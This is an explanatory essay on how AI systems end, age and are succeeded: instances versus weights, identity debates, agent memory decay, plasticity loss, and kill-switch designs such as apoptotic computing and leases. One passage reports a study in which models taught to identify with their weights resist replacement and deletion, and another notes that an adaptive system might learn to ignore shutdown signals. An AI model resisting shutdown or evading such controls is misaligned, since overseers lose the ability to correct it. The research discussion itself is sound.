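# Lifespan, obsolescence and succession among AI systems and their copies

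## Instances, versions and lineages: what can end and what can continue

The lifespan of an AI system is the length of time for which it exists or stays in use. An animal has one body that wears out and dies, and nobody can restore it from a copy. An AI system like those behind today's chatbots consists mainly of a file of numbers, and whoever holds the file can copy it exactly, run it on a thousand machines at once, or switch it off and start it again years later. The companies that make these systems also replace them often, sometimes within months. Engineers, evolutionary theorists and philosophers have therefore begun to ask questions about software that people used to ask only about living things, such as whether it ages, whether somebody should limit how long it lasts, what passes from one generation to the next, and which lines of descent survive when copies compete for computers to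 run on.

Suppose a company builds a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Training starts from random numbers and adjusts billions of them until the predictions are good. The resulting numbers are the model's *weights*. They determine how the model behaves, and ordinary use doesn't change them. The company releases these weights under the name Model 1. A *version* is one trained set of weights with its own name.

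The company loads the file onto many machines to serve its customers. Each running copy, with its own conversation or memory, is an *instance*. Someone in Lagos asking about a lease and someone in Lima repairing a spreadsheet use the same version through two instances, which share every weight but can't access each other's conversations. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported running roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. Lo and Zhao (2026) cite this figure in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* because instances that share weights and infrastructure can also fail together.

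Next the company trains the finished weights a little further on legal documents, a step known as fine-tuning, and saves the result as a separate file, Model 1-Law. This is a new version, with weights derived from Model 1's. Model 1 has not changed, and the two run side by side. A year later the company trains Model 2, starting again from random numbers, and moves its customers to it. Model 2 is the *successor*, a later system built to take over the work of an earlier one. It contains none of Model 1's weights, but much else in it may come from Model 1, such as training text that Model 1 wrote or a manner of speaking that the company wanted to keep.

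A *lineage* is a system together with all its copies and all the systems descended from it. Model 1, its instances and Model 1-Law clearly belong to one lineage. Whether Model 2 also belongs depends on what counts as descent. *The Artificial Self* (2026), an essay on how AI systems model themselves, includes such cases by describing a lineage as a succession of related models with some continuity of character. This wider sense is more useful because a developer can carry a character or a body of training data into a system whose weights are all new. A rival's product that takes over Model 1's customers but inherits nothing from it is a successor outside the lineage.

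### Four endings

| What ends | What is left | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| An instance stops | The weights, perhaps a saved transcript | Very nearly, if both survive |
| A version leaves service, its weights kept | The file | Yes, while machines and software exist to run it |
| Someone deletes the weights | Outputs, records, any descendants | No, once the last copy has gone |
| A lineage ends | No member, and no plan to make one | No, unless somebody kept a file |

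An instance's internal state can be rebuilt after it stops, so stopping is less final than it looks. As a model works through a text, it stores intermediate results for each piece of a word and uses them in later steps. According to Beckmann and Butlin (2026) in *Where is the Mind?*, when a conversation moves to another server, the operator usually doesn't send these results across, because that costs too much. Instead, the model on the new server processes the transcript again from the beginning. With the same weights, this produces the same internal state apart from tiny rounding differences. The length of the pause doesn't matter, so the procedure would work equally well for a conversation that stopped last year, provided somebody kept the transcript.

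When a model with different weights takes over a text, the words carry over but the first model's internal state is lost. Beckmann and Butlin give the example of Claude, Anthropic's model, writing a line to rhyme with "grab it". Researchers found a representation of the word "rabbit" active inside the model before it had produced any of the line. If another model took over after the first two words, it would form its own plan from those words, and the line might well end on "habit".

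*Retirement*, the withdrawal of a version from use, is the easiest ending to undo, provided the owner keeps the weights. Deletion is harder to undo and harder to carry out, since it has to reach every copy. A company can perhaps manage it if the weights never left its own data centres, but once a developer has published the weights for download, nobody can be sure that every copy is gone. Retraining on the same data would not recover the deleted weights, though it would probably produce a model that behaves similarly.

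Ending a lineage takes even more. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) includes a test scenario in which a maintainer proposes to retire a whole model series by deleting the other saved sets of weights, the fine-tuned variants and the planned successors, and building nothing further from the series. If a company only stops releasing new models, the lineage is dormant, and anyone with a copy of the weights can resume it.

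### Ageing, obsolescence and immortality

*Ageing* is a loss of reliability or ability that comes from continued running. *Obsolescence* is a loss of usefulness because something better or cheaper exists, even though the system still works as before. Model 1 is obsolete when it retires, because it answers questions as well as it did at release but its customers are leaving for other systems. Whether AI systems also age has to be measured. The stored weights stay the same, but an instance also has a conversation that grows longer, a memory that fills up and other software around it, and any of these can go wrong with time.

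A file of model weights is *ageless*, meaning that it does not decay from within, but a fire or a delete command can still destroy it. *Immortality* in the strict sense would mean that nothing could destroy it, which is true of no physical object. Tithonus, in the Greek myth, had the reverse condition, since he received eternal life without eternal youth and withered forever. Copying brings weights closer to immortality, because ten copies in ten cities will outlast a fire in any one of them. They will not outlast a cause that reaches all ten, such as a fault in software they share or a decision by their owner.

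One instance of Model 1 lasted eleven minutes, and the version was in service for fourteen months. The file is still in an archive, Model 1-Law is still used in a few offices, and the lineage has reached Model 5. These are all correct answers to different questions about how long Model 1 lasted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* separates the question of persistence (what it takes for someone existing now to exist later) from the question of population (how many there are at one time). People rarely notice the difference with human beings, because there is normally one candidate at the start and at most one at the end. Once copying is possible, nobody can say how long a system lasted without first saying what they are counting.

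### What counts as the individual

Some living things raise the same difficulty. Kulveit (2025), in *The Pando Problem*, starts from Pando, a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks that grow from a single root system. If one trunk is cut down, this can be counted as the death of a tree or as a small loss to an organism weighing some 6,600 tons. Kulveit argues that AI individuality resembles that of plants more than that of people, or is at least as strange, and lists several candidates for the individual, including the single conversation, the model, the model family and the character.

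The simplest candidate for the individual is the weights. Developers store, release and delete them, and people who worry about a model escaping usually have a copy of its weights in mind. It is less clear how much the weights could change without ending the individual. A reader's comment under *The Pando Problem* contrasts two views. One is that any change to the weights kills the AI. The other is that small, gradual changes should do no harm, since human brains change their connections all the time without anyone dying. The philosopher David Chalmers, as Beckmann and Butlin report, objects that a model taken by itself is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, that it does not change during a conversation, and that it behaves so differently across contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it.

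In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. He rejects the running hardware as the individual because successive replies in one conversation may come from New York, Texas and California, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once. The essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares the virtual entity to an online shopping cart, which is real and keeps its contents although no particular machine has to hold it. On this view, an enormous number of individuals come and go every day, most of them within minutes.

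There are two disputes about this position. The first is about a change of model in the middle of a conversation. Chalmers follows the thread of the conversation and counts one individual throughout, while Beckmann and Butlin count two, because the second model replaces the internal states of the first with its own, as in the case of the rabbit. The second dispute is with the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who denies that anything persists through a conversation. He thinks there is only a transcript and the same abstract weights between one computing step and the next, and that the lasting partner in the conversation is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin respond by pointing to how much information passes between steps. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, the prediction made at the 101st piece of text draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions (8 attention heads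 in each of 80 layers, times 100 positions), and each link carries a signal of 128 numbers. That is far more than the transcript holds, but it does not settle whether a mind continues through the conversation.

A conversation can also change character halfway, such as when a user tricks the model into dropping its usual restraint. This gives some support to another candidate, the character or persona, which is a stable set of dispositions that a model takes up across conversations. Beckmann and Butlin cite an experiment that prompted models to play 275 different roles and recorded their internal activity. In one of the models, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles, so characters seem to have a fairly simple structure inside the network. Beckmann and Butlin consider the conversational instance and two persona-based views the strongest candidates, but don't choose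 between them. A character could outlive the weights that first carried it. Kulveit thinks a developer with enough data could probably fine-tune a different model into the same character with decent fidelity, but that standard is a weakness because it makes survival a matter of degree.

In *Personal Identity* (1971), Derek Parfit considered a man whose brain surgeons divide, placing each half in a new body, so that two people wake with his character and his apparent memories. Parfit's readers would agree that the man survives if only one transplant works, so Parfit asks of the other case, "How could a double success be a failure?" Yet the man cannot be identical with two different people. Parfit concludes that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, which can branch and most of which comes in degrees, rather than identity, which is one-to-one. The lecture notes *Parfit on Identity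 and Continuity* distinguish direct connection, such as overlapping memories, from continuity, which is a chain of such connections. A lineage could have continuity without direct connection if each version resembled the one before it but the fifth had almost nothing in common with the first.

The cases Parfit had to imagine for people are routine for software, and he would not have found the software cases puzzling. He wrote that no one supposes the question of whether something is still the same machine must always have an answer. Convention can settle that question, at least for a machine with no interests of its own, and it becomes pressing only if some AI systems can be harmed. Philosophers also disagree about the human case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Sosa and Merricks among those who hold, against Parfit, that identity itself is important.

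The choice still has practical effects, because developers can train an answer into a model. Hao and Ho fine-tuned five models on short dialogues that defined "I" as the weights, the running instance, the model family, the goal or the preferences, without expressing any wishes or value judgements. Models taught that they were their weights then rejected a proposal to replace those weights and delete every copy 45 percentage points more often than before the training. They approved a maintainer's proposal to shut them down and delete their parameters in 74% of cases when an identical deployment would continue elsewhere, and in 18% when an unrelated system would take over. Models taught that they were a running process never accepted an identical deployment as themselves. These results come from choices between labelled options in written scenarios. They show that a model's reaction to deletion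 depends partly on a definition that somebody chose, but they cannot show which definition is right. *The Artificial Self* similarly argues that replacement looks like death to a system that identifies with its weights and like a stage of life to one that identifies with its family or character.

Researchers can study what happens to instances, versions and lineages without first deciding what the individual is. They can ask whether a system that does not decay by itself needs a limit on its lifetime, and whether imposing one would be wrong. They can also ask what a population of such systems gains or loses when newer members replace older ones, how much of a system passes to its successors and how much changes on the way, and which lineages last when copies and variants compete for the same computers.

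## How AI systems deteriorate while they run

AI systems can age, although people often conclude that they can't because a file of weights doesn't decay. Programmers made the same argument about ordinary software decades ago. In *Software Aging*, the software engineer Parnas (1994) imagined a colleague protesting that a program is mathematics, and that a theorem correct 200 years ago will still be correct tomorrow. He agreed but thought this was beside the point. A program he wrote in 1960 would still do its job perfectly if he could find the right computer, but nobody would use it because users had come to expect much more.

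Parnas described how programs decline through what he called "ignorant surgery". People who don't understand a program's design keep altering it, their changes contradict the design, and eventually nobody understands the result. He had heard of old products with more than 2,000 known, unrepaired bugs.

Some programs slow down the longer they run because they fail to release memory they have finished using. Unlike the two earlier problems, this one comes from running the program. Parnas compared it to kidney failure and refused to count it as ageing, because a clean-up cures it. The engineers who studied planned restarts nevertheless called it software ageing, and the name fits, since the slowdown builds up with continued running.

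### When to restart

Huang, Kintala and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories proposed, in *Software rejuvenation* (1995), deliberately stopping a program, preferably while it is idle, and immediately restarting it from a clean internal state. The restart doesn't fix the underlying fault and only clears the errors that have accumulated because of it. Clearing them can matter a great deal. In the Patriot missile system, which Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi cite in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation* (2000), accumulated software errors led to a failure that killed people.

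A restart has its own price, so somebody has to decide how often to do it. Suppose that a program which has run for *t* days fails at a rate of *a·t* failures per day. Over an interval of *T* days, the expected number of failures is the sum of these rates, *aT²/2*. Let each failure cost *F*, and assume that the operator patches it without clearing the accumulated mess, so a failure does not reset the program's age. A planned restart costs *R* and does reset it. The cost per day is then

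C(T) = (R + F·a·T²/2) / T = R/T + F·a·T/2

Waiting longer spreads the cost of the restart over more days but lets failures multiply. The total is lowest where the two terms are equal, which gives

T = √(2R/(aF))

With R = 1, F = 50 and a = 0.001 per day squared, the best interval is about 6.3 days, at a cost of 0.32 per day. Restarting every day would cost 1.03 per day, and restarting every 30 days would cost 0.78. Because the rule takes a square root, an operator who underestimates *a* by a factor of four will wait only twice as long as the best interval, which raises the cost by a quarter.

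Planned restarts help only if a program's failure rate rises with age. If the rate is constant, the best policy is never to schedule one. Dohi and his co-authors prove a related result for a program that runs safely at first and then enters a degraded state in which it can fail. If the failure rate in that state is constant, the operator should restart as soon as the program degrades or not at all. Waiting for a planned period before restarting can help only if the rate keeps rising. They also doubt that repairing a crashed program makes it as good as new, and their second model adds a restart after every repair.

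A restart also discards unfinished work. *Minimizing Completion Time of a Program by Checkpointing and Rejuvenation*, by Garg, Huang and colleagues, therefore combines restarts with checkpoints, which save a program's progress. This works well when the progress and the accumulated errors are stored separately, as when a billing program keeps its accounts in a database and its errors in working memory. They are harder to separate in an AI agent that remembers its users, because the same accumulated material causes trouble and makes the agent useful.

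### Agents that keep a memory

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, built a test called AgingBench for agents of this sort, which combine a language model with a memory that lasts from one session to the next. The model's weights stay frozen throughout. What changes is the memory, according to the rule

M(t+1) = U(M(t), H(t); θ)

Here M(t) is the memory before session *t*, H(t) is the dialogue of that session, and U is the procedure that writes the new memory. The settings θ include the model that writes the memory, its instructions and any word limit. U can access earlier conversations only through the old memory, so a detail lost at one step can't come back unless the user repeats it.

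Zhu and colleagues distinguish four mechanisms of ageing. In *compression* ageing, the system loses details as it writes and rewrites its memory. In session 4, one simulated user mentioned being loyal to a skincare brand. A memory system that rewrote its summary after every session kept the brand until session 30, but the line mentioning it moved from 40% to 93% of the way through the growing text. The summary then repeatedly exceeded its word limit, so the software cut off the end, and by session 35 the brand was gone.

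*Interference* ageing can occur without such loss. A user's library membership number may still be stored, but an uncle's and a cousin's numbers arrive in later sessions, and the agent may retrieve one of those instead. *Revision* ageing concerns facts that change, as when a user moves to a different coworking space and the agent still names the old one. *Maintenance* ageing follows an operation on the agent, such as putting a different model in charge of its memory, and resembles Parnas's ignorant surgery more than wear from running.

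The benchmark covers six scenarios: research, lifestyle, project decisions, software planning, a personal notebook, and a mixture of travel, shopping and email. Zhu and colleagues tested ten memory systems and six models from the GPT and Claude families in over 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions. The main runs had 50 sessions and about 122,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The user stated the basic facts in the first eight sessions, and the agent then answered questions at ten checkpoints up to session 50. The benchmark scored the answers using fixed rules. A strong model given the whole history answered 99% of the questions correctly, so impossible questions can't explain a falling score.

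To find where a fault lies, the experimenters asked the same questions under three conditions:

- P1: the agent works as deployed.
- P2: a perfect search, or oracle, supplies every relevant item from the agent's own store.
- P3: the oracle supplies the relevant passages from the original conversations.

The gain in accuracy from P1 to P2 measures failures in search. The gain from P2 to P3 measures failures in writing the memory, and any errors left under P3 are the model's failures to use good evidence. For memories included in full in the model's prompt, which have no search step, the experimenters skipped P2 and checked whether the memory text still contained the answer.

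In one example, a user's budget app worked with ZephyrBank and a friend's app worked with StarlingBank. When asked at session 50 which bank the user's app worked with, six of seven memory systems answered StarlingBank. A perfect search corrected three of them. The other three needed the original conversation because their memories had lost the link between the user's app and its bank. The six identical answers did not show which repair each system needed.

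The table gives results for five of the ten memory systems. The first number in each cell is for gpt-4o-mini and the second is for the newer gpt-6-luna.

| Memory system | Facts gone from memory by session 50 | Fall in accuracy on facts still held | Changed facts answered with an old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG (stores every exchange and searches it) | 0% / 0% | 37 / 37 points | 57% / 54% |
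| Self-managed (the model edits a notebook) | 76% / 9% | 17 / 3 points | 50% / 6% |
| Summarize (rewrites one summary each session) | 88% / 56% | 15 / 21 points | 56% / 13% |
| Consolidating (keeps the last session, summarises the rest) | 88% / 97% | 16 / 17 points | 19% / 4% |
| MemoryOS (files exchanges under topics and a user profile) | 0% / 0% | 35 / 22 points | 87% / 85% |

No system does best in every column. Systems that keep every entry also keep outdated values alongside new ones, and the right entry gets harder to find. Systems that rewrite their memories keep up with changes better but lose facts that never changed. A better model greatly improves the notebook, which the model writes itself, but barely helps naive RAG, where a search selects what the model sees.

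Giving the model the complete history avoids both problems if the model can handle the length. With the full history, gpt-4o-mini answered 8% of the fact questions correctly at session 50, gpt-6-luna 94% and Claude Haiku 5.5 97%. Newer models have therefore nearly eliminated this kind of ageing for simple facts over 50 sessions, but it persists for answers that the agent must work out from a long series of changes. In 200-session runs, gpt-6-luna had the full history of a fact that had taken 30 successive values. It named the current value correctly 83% of the time but counted the values correctly 6% of the time. When there were six values, it counted them correctly 92% of the time.

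Users may not notice the decline. As competing facts accumulated, the agent with naive RAG rarely said it did not know and more often gave a value that belonged to someone else. Accuracy was even lower when a request depended on a fact without asking for it, as in "draft an email to my current nutritionist", and most of the failed replies did not ask the user for the missing detail.

These are simulated conversations with planted facts, and most questions have a name or a number as the answer, so they don't measure how fast an agent declines in a real office. But they do show that frozen weights don't guarantee steady performance.

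### Swapping the model behind a memory

Companies replace their models often, and an agent's memory may outlast the model that wrote it. Zhu and colleagues isolated the effect of such a replacement on the memory. They let one model build the memory for 30 sessions, then had another model from the same family do all further writing, while the original model continued to answer the questions. In a control run, the original model did all the writing. They compared how many of the facts in memory at session 8 survived to session 50 with and without the swap.

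The numbers below are the extra percentage points of facts lost because of the swap. A negative number means that the swap saved facts.

| Memory system | gpt-4o-mini to gpt-6-luna | gpt-6-luna to gpt-4o-mini | Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 to Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-managed | −21 | +18 | −1 | 0 |
| Summarize | −3 | +24 | +22 | −5 |
| Consolidating | +7 | −1 | +64 | −4 |
| Mem0 (extracts facts into separate entries) | −1 | +1 | +2 | +3 |

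The notebook results in the GPT runs are unsurprising, since the better note-taker rescues facts and the worse one destroys them. In one run without any swap, the older model, gpt-4o-mini, deleted 86 notes in a single update and left five.

The 64-point loss came from upgrading Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5. When each model ran the Consolidating memory alone, Haiku 4.5 lost 30% of the facts by session 50, and the newer Haiku 5.5 lost 88%. When Haiku 5.5 took over a memory that Haiku 4.5 had kept reasonably intact, it rewrote the memory in its own way and lost most of the contents. A company that compared the two models only on fresh questions would not see this problem. Mem0 and the other systems that store separate entries barely changed, because a new model has little reason to rewrite existing entries.

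Results vary widely around these averages. The two notebook results for the GPT models have standard deviations of 30 and 25 points across 18 simulated histories, giving standard errors of about 7 and 6 points, so both effects are probably real. The 24-point loss for Summarize is much less certain, with a standard deviation of 50 points. The histories also share some background conversation, so they aren't fully independent. A company would normally change both the answering model and the writing model, which could offset some of the damage or add to it.

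### When the weights keep changing

The discussion so far has assumed that the weights stay fixed. If a developer keeps training a network on new data for as long as it is in use, the network itself can deteriorate. *Loss of plasticity* is a decline in its ability to learn new things. It differs from forgetting, which is a decline in performance on things already learned.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, showed that a network can gradually lose its ability to learn. They trained one on a long series of equally difficult tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. It reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did no better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers. In another experiment, a network controlled a simulated ant that had to walk forwards. Even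 on a floor that never changed, the ant improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, and after 20 million it failed every attempt.

Part of the explanation lies in the network's individual units. A common type of unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on when it is positive. *Load Balancing Neurons* (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2026) tracks each unit's firing rate, the fraction of inputs for which it is active. A unit that never fires contributes nothing and receives no training signal, so ordinary training can't revive it. One that always fires passes every input along unchanged and adds no flexibility. For a unit with firing rate *p*, knowing whether it fired gives −p log₂p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits of information, which is zero at both extremes and peaks at one bit when the unit fires half the time. In the picture tasks, standard training drove most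 units towards a firing rate of zero as accuracy fell.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, gives fresh random weights to a few of the least-used units during training. In one network's last layer of 512 units, this meant about one replacement every 200 updates. The algorithm sets a new unit's outgoing weights to zero, so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does, and then protects the unit from replacement for a while. In a test where the network had to recognise more and more kinds of object, a network with standard training ended up 5% less accurate than one retrained from scratch, and continual backpropagation removed this deficit.

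Robine and colleagues object that resetting units can destroy useful features and treats the damage only after it has happened. Their method shifts each unit's threshold to keep its firing rate within a target range, and it matched or beat the reset methods on both their image benchmarks. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025), by Oh, Park and colleagues, scales the weights down slightly at every step, because weights that grow unchecked are one of the main causes of the problem. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) changes the rule by which a unit turns input into output, and tests this alongside resets and penalties on changing the weights. Several remedies work for small image networks, but their ranking varies from test to test, and one reset method that Robine and colleagues tried did worse on the growing set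 of objects than no remedy at all.

For language models the evidence is newer and thinner. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters (weights, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary) on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. At intervals they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and threw the copy away. At first, practice on other languages helped with Vietnamese. Eventually every model began to learn it more slowly, the smallest after one round of the eight languages and an 83-million-parameter model after seven. They fitted the onset to

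T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

where *P* is the number of parameters and *T* counts blocks of 5 billion tokens. Doubling a model's size delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts an onset at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with seven billion. Both are extrapolations, the second to a model 22 times larger than any in the experiment, and the effects were small enough for differences between the training languages to obscure them.

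*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that benchmarks exaggerate the problem by switching tasks abruptly, when real data usually change gradually. Abrupt switches may well make the problem look more severe, but they can't fully explain it, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found the same decline in three small models trained on all eight languages mixed together, with no switches. They did not test remedies, and none of their measurements inside the networks tracked the decline consistently. It is unknown whether the methods that work on image networks would keep a large language model able to learn indefinitely.

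### What a reset cures and what it costs

Restarting a program clears leaked memory and other problems that have built up in the running process, but it causes a short interruption and loses any unsaved work. A chatbot with no memory between conversations is effectively restarted each time a new one begins.

Restarting an agent and reloading its old memory cures none of the faults that AgingBench measures, because they are in the memory. Wiping the memory does remove outdated and competing entries, but the agent also loses everything it knew about its user. This changes the restart calculation. Suppose the memory makes the agent more useful by an amount that grows with age as *b·t* per day. The best interval between wipes becomes

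T = √(2R/(aF − b))

With the earlier numbers, *aF* is 0.05. If *b* is 0.04, the interval grows from 6.3 days to about 14, and if *b* is 0.05 or more, the operator should never wipe the memory. A real memory won't follow such a neat line, but an agent that learns a lot about its user can be worth keeping even as its errors increase.

A less drastic fix is to rebuild the memory from the original conversations. When given the relevant passages, gpt-6-luna still answered 97% to 98% of the questions correctly at session 50, so most of its errors came from the memory and the search. Rebuilding requires keeping the transcripts, which takes up storage and may conflict with a user's wish to have them deleted. Switching to a better model without rebuilding the memory can't recover lost facts, and it can lose more, as happened with the Haiku upgrade.

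Restarting the machine does not fix lost plasticity, because the damage is in the weights and the same weights are loaded again. Going back to an earlier saved file restores the ability to learn but loses whatever the network has learned since. In small networks, resetting a few units at a time, or keeping them balanced from the start, avoids most of that loss. Where these methods fail or nobody has tested them, the remedy is to replace the network. According to Dohare and colleagues, the usual way to take in a substantial amount of new data is to discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data, which may cost millions of dollars each time for a large language model.

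## How a built-in limit on lifetime works, and how copying undoes it

A *built-in limit* ends a system after a set time, a set number of uses or copies, or the loss of a permission signal, without an operator deciding to end it. Restarting a program, wiping a memory and replacing a network all require such a decision. For a language model, the limit has to be in the software that loads and runs the weights, because ordinary use doesn't change the weights and so their file can't record time, uses or copies. Most designs stop an instance but leave the file intact, which makes the ending easy to undo. A limit that also deletes the file is more final, but it does far more damage if it triggers by mistake.

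### Clocks and counters

The simplest limit is a clock. The designer sets an end date or a maximum running time, and the software shuts the system down when the clock reaches it. Trial versions of commercial programs have long worked this way. Everyone can plan for the shutdown, but it comes at the set time whether the system is faulty or useful. If the clock runs fast, users lose the service early and must wait for somebody to extend the date.

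A limit on uses shuts the system down after a set number of requests, say 10,000. How long the system lasts then depends on how often it is used, so a busy system may reach its limit in a day and an idle one never will. The system can also shut down too early because requests that did no work still count, as when a network fault makes another program send the same request hundreds of times. The owner then has to pay for a new allowance or grant one.

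A copy counter limits growth instead of age. Each system carries a number, say 20. When it copies itself, the original and the copy both continue with a number one lower, and each stops when its number reaches zero. Copies that don't add to the population, such as backups, also lower the number, so they can trigger the limit falsely. An operator who makes a backup every night would use up an allowance of 20 in under three weeks with only one system running.

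Copying a system also copies its counter. Two copies of a system with 1,000 uses left have 2,000 uses between them, unless both share a single counter stored outside them.

### Death by default

A designer can also reverse the rule, so that the system stops unless it keeps receiving a signal to continue. Roy Sterritt, a computer scientist at the University of Ulster, has worked on this idea since 2002, often with Mike Hinchey of NASA. They call it *apoptotic computing*, after apoptosis, the process by which a cell destroys itself.

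A cell has a built-in self-destruct programme, which chemical "stay alive" signals from its surroundings hold back. When the signals stop, the cell shrinks, breaks down its own proteins and splits into small wrapped fragments, which other cells consume. A cell that dies from injury instead leaks toxic substances into the tissue. As Sterritt and Hinchey explain in *Apoptosis and Self-Destruct* (2004), a dividing cell receives a self-destruct signal at the same moment and survives only if another signal overrides it. Division is when the body is most at risk, because even one cell among billions can start a tumour if it can't stop dividing.

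Their case for copying this in software begins with a server called omega, which its operators had retired after moving its work elsewhere. A few years later, somebody gave the name to a new computer, and it began to receive mail that relay machines had been holding until omega came back. Much of it was three years old. A software agent that travels between machines could likewise arrive late, with valid credentials, and install an upgrade that was years out of date. If the agent had needed a stay-alive signal to keep running, it would have ended long before, while it was stranded on a relay.

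*Apoptotic Robotics* (Sterritt, 2011) distinguishes two kinds of self-destruction. In *weak* apoptotic computing, the more familiar kind, a system destroys itself when it detects a fault or receives a command to do so. In *strong* apoptotic computing, it destroys itself unless it keeps receiving stay-alive signals. The two differ most when messages are lost, because a weak system that misses its command keeps running, while a strong system that stops receiving signals destroys itself. Sterritt's example is an agent carrying password updates that ends up on a hostile machine, where a self-destruct command would never reach it.

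He also argues that a system can't be relied on to detect its own faults. Its sensors may miss a fault, or it may have learned behaviour that hides the fault, so the trigger should come from outside. A robot that adapts might learn to ignore a self-destruct command. Death by default addresses this problem less well than he suggests, because the robot might also learn to ignore a missing signal. It works only if learning can't alter the mechanism that shuts the robot down.

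Under the strong design, a system cannot distinguish a break in communication from a withdrawal of permission. Suppose a controller sends a signal every hour and the network loses 1% of them at random. A system that stops at the first missed signal will stop wrongly about 88 times a year (8,760 hours × 0.01). If it waits for three misses in a row, the rate falls to about 8,760 × 0.01³, or less than once a century, but it may run for up to three hours after somebody withdraws permission, instead of one. Ten thousand copies with the three-miss rule would still produce about 88 false stops a year in total. Real losses also come in clusters, and a four-hour network failure, or an attacker who blocks the channel, would stop every copy at once.

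Sterritt accepts that many systems don't need anything so drastic. He proposes putting these into a forced sleep instead, from which they can wake with their work intact after a false alarm.

### A spacecraft swarm that needs permission to continue

The most detailed application was a NASA concept mission called the Autonomous Nano-Technology Swarm (ANTS). A factory ship would assemble 1,000 tiny spacecraft and release them to explore the asteroid belt, with a launch expected between 2020 and 2030. The planners assumed that 60% to 70% of the craft would be lost on entering the belt. Most craft would be workers with one instrument each. Other craft, called rulers, would choose which asteroids to study and direct the workers, while messengers would relay communications within the swarm and to Earth.

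Each craft would need a stay-alive signal. A worker's ruler would withdraw the signal if the worker endangered the mission and failed to repair itself, or after a collision or damage from a solar storm. The remaining craft would stop working after several months, because continuous recharging would leave their batteries with too little capacity. Sterritt and Hinchey thought the method suited NASA because mission control is a trusted, private environment, with few of the security problems that agents face on open networks.

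*Autonomic and Apoptotic, Aeronautical and Aerospace Systems* (Sterritt and Hinchey, 2015), a patent held by the US government, describes a swarm in which a replacement is created automatically whenever an agent self-destructs. The replacement need not be a clone if it does an equivalent job. An existing agent may change its role instead. In a sample program, a worker whose instrument has failed checks whether it can become a ruler, a messenger or a shield for other workers, and destroys itself only if it can't.

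The patent also gives each agent a score for performance and trust, called "self-esteem". Agents with high scores may clone themselves faster, and those whose scores fall below a threshold self-destruct. In some of the claims, which set out what the patent protects, an agent instructed to create a replacement does so unless it receives a signal telling it not to. Losing that signal therefore produces a new or altered agent, whereas losing a stay-alive signal would have removed one.

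These mechanisms limit the life of individual agents so that the swarm can last longer, much as a body outlives most of its cells. They would not limit the lifespan of a lineage, which automatic replacement is meant to prolong.

Much of this work consisted of proposals. In 2004 Sterritt and Hinchey offered apoptosis for general software agents only as a concept, because the field had no agreed approach to agent security. ANTS was a mission plan, and a patent doesn't show that anyone has built the mechanism it describes. Sterritt's 2011 survey lists some working software. A master's student, David Jones, implemented stay-alive and self-destruct signals to study how much memory they needed, and Olsen and colleagues developed HADES, a multi-agent system with rules for each agent's replication, repair, movement and self-induced death. Most of the other work in the survey used the weak form, in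 which a signal triggers death.

### Leases, the everyday version

Ordinary computing often uses permissions that expire unless renewed, called *leases*. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) applies them to shared files. A workstation keeps a local copy of a file to avoid fetching it repeatedly, but the copy goes out of date if someone else changes the original. Under a lease, the server blocks changes to the file for a fixed time, such as 10 seconds, unless the workstation approves them. The workstation can read its copy without checking with the server until the lease expires, and then it has to renew.

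If another user wants to change the file, the server requests approval from every leaseholder. A workstation that has crashed can't respond, so the server waits for the workstation's lease to run out and then allows the change, without anyone having to find out what happened to the workstation. If the server itself crashes, it can recover safely by storing the length of the longest lease it has granted and waiting that long after it restarts before allowing changes.

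A short lease limits the wait but needs frequent renewal. If a workstation reads a file *R* times per second and each lease lasts *t* seconds, one request covers the read that prompted it and about *Rt* more. The share of reads that require a message to the server is therefore

1 / (1 + R·t)

Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads per second on their system. At that rate, a 10-second lease cuts the number of checks to about 10% of what it would be if every read needed one, and a 30-second lease cuts it to about 4%. Because checks made up 30% of the server's traffic, the 10-second lease reduced total traffic by 27%, which brought it within 5% of the traffic under a permanent lease. Most of the reduction came from the first few seconds of lease time, so there was little reason to grant long leases.

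A lease can fail if the workstation's clock runs slow, because the workstation keeps using the lease after it has expired on the server and may read outdated data. A fast clock only makes the workstation renew too soon. Gray and Cheriton therefore have the workstation subtract from its lease the time the message took to arrive, plus an allowance for disagreement between the clocks. A death-by-default system needs the same margin so that its controller can be sure the system has stopped.

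A false alarm does little harm with a lease, because only the right to use something expires, and the workstation carries on and requests it again. An agent that destroys itself after a missed signal may lose unsaved work and everything in its memory, which probably helps explain why leases spread and apoptotic computing didn't. Leases are also designed for holders that may crash but don't cheat. A workstation that ignored the end of its lease could keep reading its old copy, and the server could only refuse to give it anything new.

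### Mortal computation

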